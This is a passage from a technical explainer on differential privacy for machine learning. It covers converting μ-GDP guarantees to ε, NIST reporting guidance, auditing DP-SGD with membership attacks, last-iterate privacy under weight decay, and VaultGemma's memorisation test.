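A μ-GDP guarantee has no exact equivalent among guarantees with δ = 0. A guarantee of ε = 1 with δ = 0 limits an attack's true positive rate to 2.7 times its false positive rate, however low the false positive rate is. Under μ-GDP, the maximum ratio rises as the false positive rate falls. At μ = 1, it is about 9 at a false positive rate of 1% and 55 at a rate of 10⁻⁵.

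The conversion therefore depends on which false positive rate α one cares about. Matching the ratios at α gives

μ = Φ⁻¹(e^ε · α) − Φ⁻¹(α)

for small α. For ε = 1, this is 0.40 at α = 1% and 0.23 at α = 10⁻⁵. Kulynych and Honkela repeat the exercise with two other measures of risk: the share of the attacker's "present" verdicts that are correct, and the usual δ. The results are similar. They recommend μ = ε/5 as a cautious general rule and μ = ε/3 where rare events do not matter.

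### What guidance asks for

In draft guidance for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Near and Darais (2023) warn that readers cannot directly compare guarantees with different δ. In their example, the same guarantee, ρ = 0.1, converts to ε = 1.45 at δ = 10⁻² and to ε = 4.39 at δ = 10⁻²⁰.

The draft calls for organisations to publish the original parameters, such as ρ, along with any converted ε, so that others can repeat the conversion at another δ. It suggests δ = 10⁻⁵ for most conversions. For algorithms with many steps, it recommends Rényi differential privacy, zCDP or μ-GDP over (ε, δ), because a guarantee known only as an (ε, δ) pair does not rule out outright disclosure. According to the draft, the choice of what counts as one record is in many ways more important than ε, and the default should be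 to protect everything a user contributes.

Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) completed the final version under the same title. According to NIST, their changes made the draft's language more precise.

Two other projects have worked on standard formats. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) presents a card that lists the protected unit, the variant of differential privacy and its parameters, and any quantities left unprotected. For *We Need a Standard* (2025), researchers asked experts what a privacy label should contain, and the answers included the privacy parameters, the mechanism, the algorithm's settings and the results of practical attacks.

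For DP-SGD, the algorithm's settings are especially useful to report, because anyone who knows q, σ, T, the adjacency rule and how the software drew its batches can compute the whole (ε, δ) curve with the best accountant available at the time. VaultGemma's developers published all of these except q.

### Measuring leakage by attack

All these numbers are upper limits on what an attacker can achieve. An audit estimates a lower limit by attacking real training runs. The auditor adds a record to some runs, leaves it out of others, and measures how often an attack distinguishes the two groups.

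Suppose the attack has a true positive rate of 39% and a false positive rate of 10%. Ignoring sampling error, the definition of differential privacy then implies that ε is at least ln(0.39/0.10) ≈ 1.4. If the auditor also assumes that the run's trade-off curve is Gaussian, the same rates imply that μ is at least 1.0, and so ε is at least 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Auditors often convert through μ because measuring a tiny false positive rate directly would take an enormous number of runs.

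Audits nearly reach the accountant's figure when they use the strongest attackers. Gomez and colleagues cite experiments from 2021 and 2023 by Milad Nasr and colleagues, in which the attacker may choose the entire training dataset. The theory predicts this close match because some datasets reproduce the dominating pair exactly.

The older composition rules could not produce this agreement. Under strong composition, an auditor who found a large gap could not have known whether it came from the attack or from a loose privacy bound. With a lossless accountant, the gap must come from the attack, the data or the attacker's limited access.

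Training thousands of models for an audit takes a lot of compute. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025), an audit for production systems should require only one or two training runs, use only the final output, and detect any leakage above the theoretical bound.

Current methods meet some of these requirements at the expense of others. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes an audit that plants many records in a single run and observes the training steps. It assumes that the attack's total score is close to Gaussian, so it doesn't need to search for a good threshold. At 95% confidence, its lower bounds reached 63% to 84% of the theoretical ε for DP-SGD. It also detected implementation errors that earlier audits missed. One tested error was adding noise for a clipping bound of C/2 while clipping gradients at C. An accountant cannot detect this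 error because it uses the σ that the engineer enters, not the noise actually added.

Attacks become much weaker under realistic restrictions, as Nasr and colleagues found in 2021. This suggests that a typical record in an ordinary dataset is at less risk than the worst case, but it does not prove that the model leaks less than the bound, since someone may find a better attack.

### When only the final model is public

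Accountants for DP-SGD compute ε for an attacker who sees every step, but developers usually publish only the final model or just let people query it. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) identifies this difference as one possible reason for the gap between proved and measured values of ε.

Hiding the intermediate models does not always help. In a run of 10,000 steps without sampling at σ = 100, one record could push the model in the same direction by the full clipping length at every step, while all other gradients are zero. The final model reveals the total of the noisy sums. In units of the clipping bound, the record shifts this total by 10,000, and the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 100 × √10,000 = 10,000. So μ = 1 and ε ≈ 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, the same as if the attacker had seen every step.

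Now suppose the software also shrinks all parameters by 1% after each step, a common technique called weight decay. The record's early contributions fade. However long training continues, its total shift levels off at 100 and the noise at about 709, so μ settles at 0.14. This lowers ε to about 0.5 against an attacker who sees only the final model, but ε is still 4.4 against one who sees every step.

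This calculation covers only one dataset. In a neural network, the gradients of other examples depend on the current parameters, so they can preserve or amplify an early difference that weight decay would otherwise erase. Proofs about the last iterate (the final model alone) exclude this by assumption. Jason Altschuler and Kunal Talwar showed in 2022 that the privacy loss stops growing after a certain number of steps if the loss function is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped) and the parameters stay within a bounded region. Jiayuan Ye and Reza Shokri obtained a similar result that year for smooth, strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere. Neither result applies to a language model such as VaultGemma, whose loss is not convex.

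Two recent audits appeared to show that the final model alone can leak almost as much as the standard bound allows. In one of them, Annamalai and De Cristofaro trained a CIFAR-10 model from worst-case starting parameters. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) rechecks both audits and finds that the auditors tried many thresholds on the same attack scores and kept the one with the highest lower bound, without correcting for the choice. Some threshold will give a high bound by chance, so the resulting bounds do not hold at the stated confidence.

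For one of the audits, the best valid lower bound is 74% smaller than the original at a theoretical ε of 1, but only 12% smaller at an ε of 10. The evidence that a final model can leak nearly as much as its theoretical ε allows is therefore much stronger for large budgets than for small ones.

### VaultGemma's memorisation test

VaultGemma's developers tested for a more concrete kind of leakage, the reproduction of training text. They drew about a million samples from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They counted a continuation as exactly memorised if every token matched, and as approximately memorised if it was within an edit distance of 10%. According to *VaultGemma*, every Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some memorisation, while VaultGemma showed none. VaultGemma used the older architecture and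 training recipe of Gemma 2, so newer methods do not explain the result.

The privacy guarantee predicts this outcome. Suppose a model trained without a given sequence has a one-in-two chance of getting each of the 50 tokens right, or about 10⁻¹⁵ for the whole continuation. Including the sequence can raise this to at most e² · 10⁻¹⁵ + δ, which is almost entirely δ. Over a million such samples, the expected number of exact matches is at most about 0.0001. The Rényi budget of ε = 3.4 gives the same bound, so the test cannot show which accountant is closer to the truth.

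The test alone would also be weaker evidence than the guarantee. If a million random samples contain no matches, we can be 95% confident that the memorisation rate is below about three per million. Up to about 30,000 of the roughly ten billion training sequences could still be memorised. The guarantee limits the expected number to about one for text this unpredictable that occurs only once in the data.
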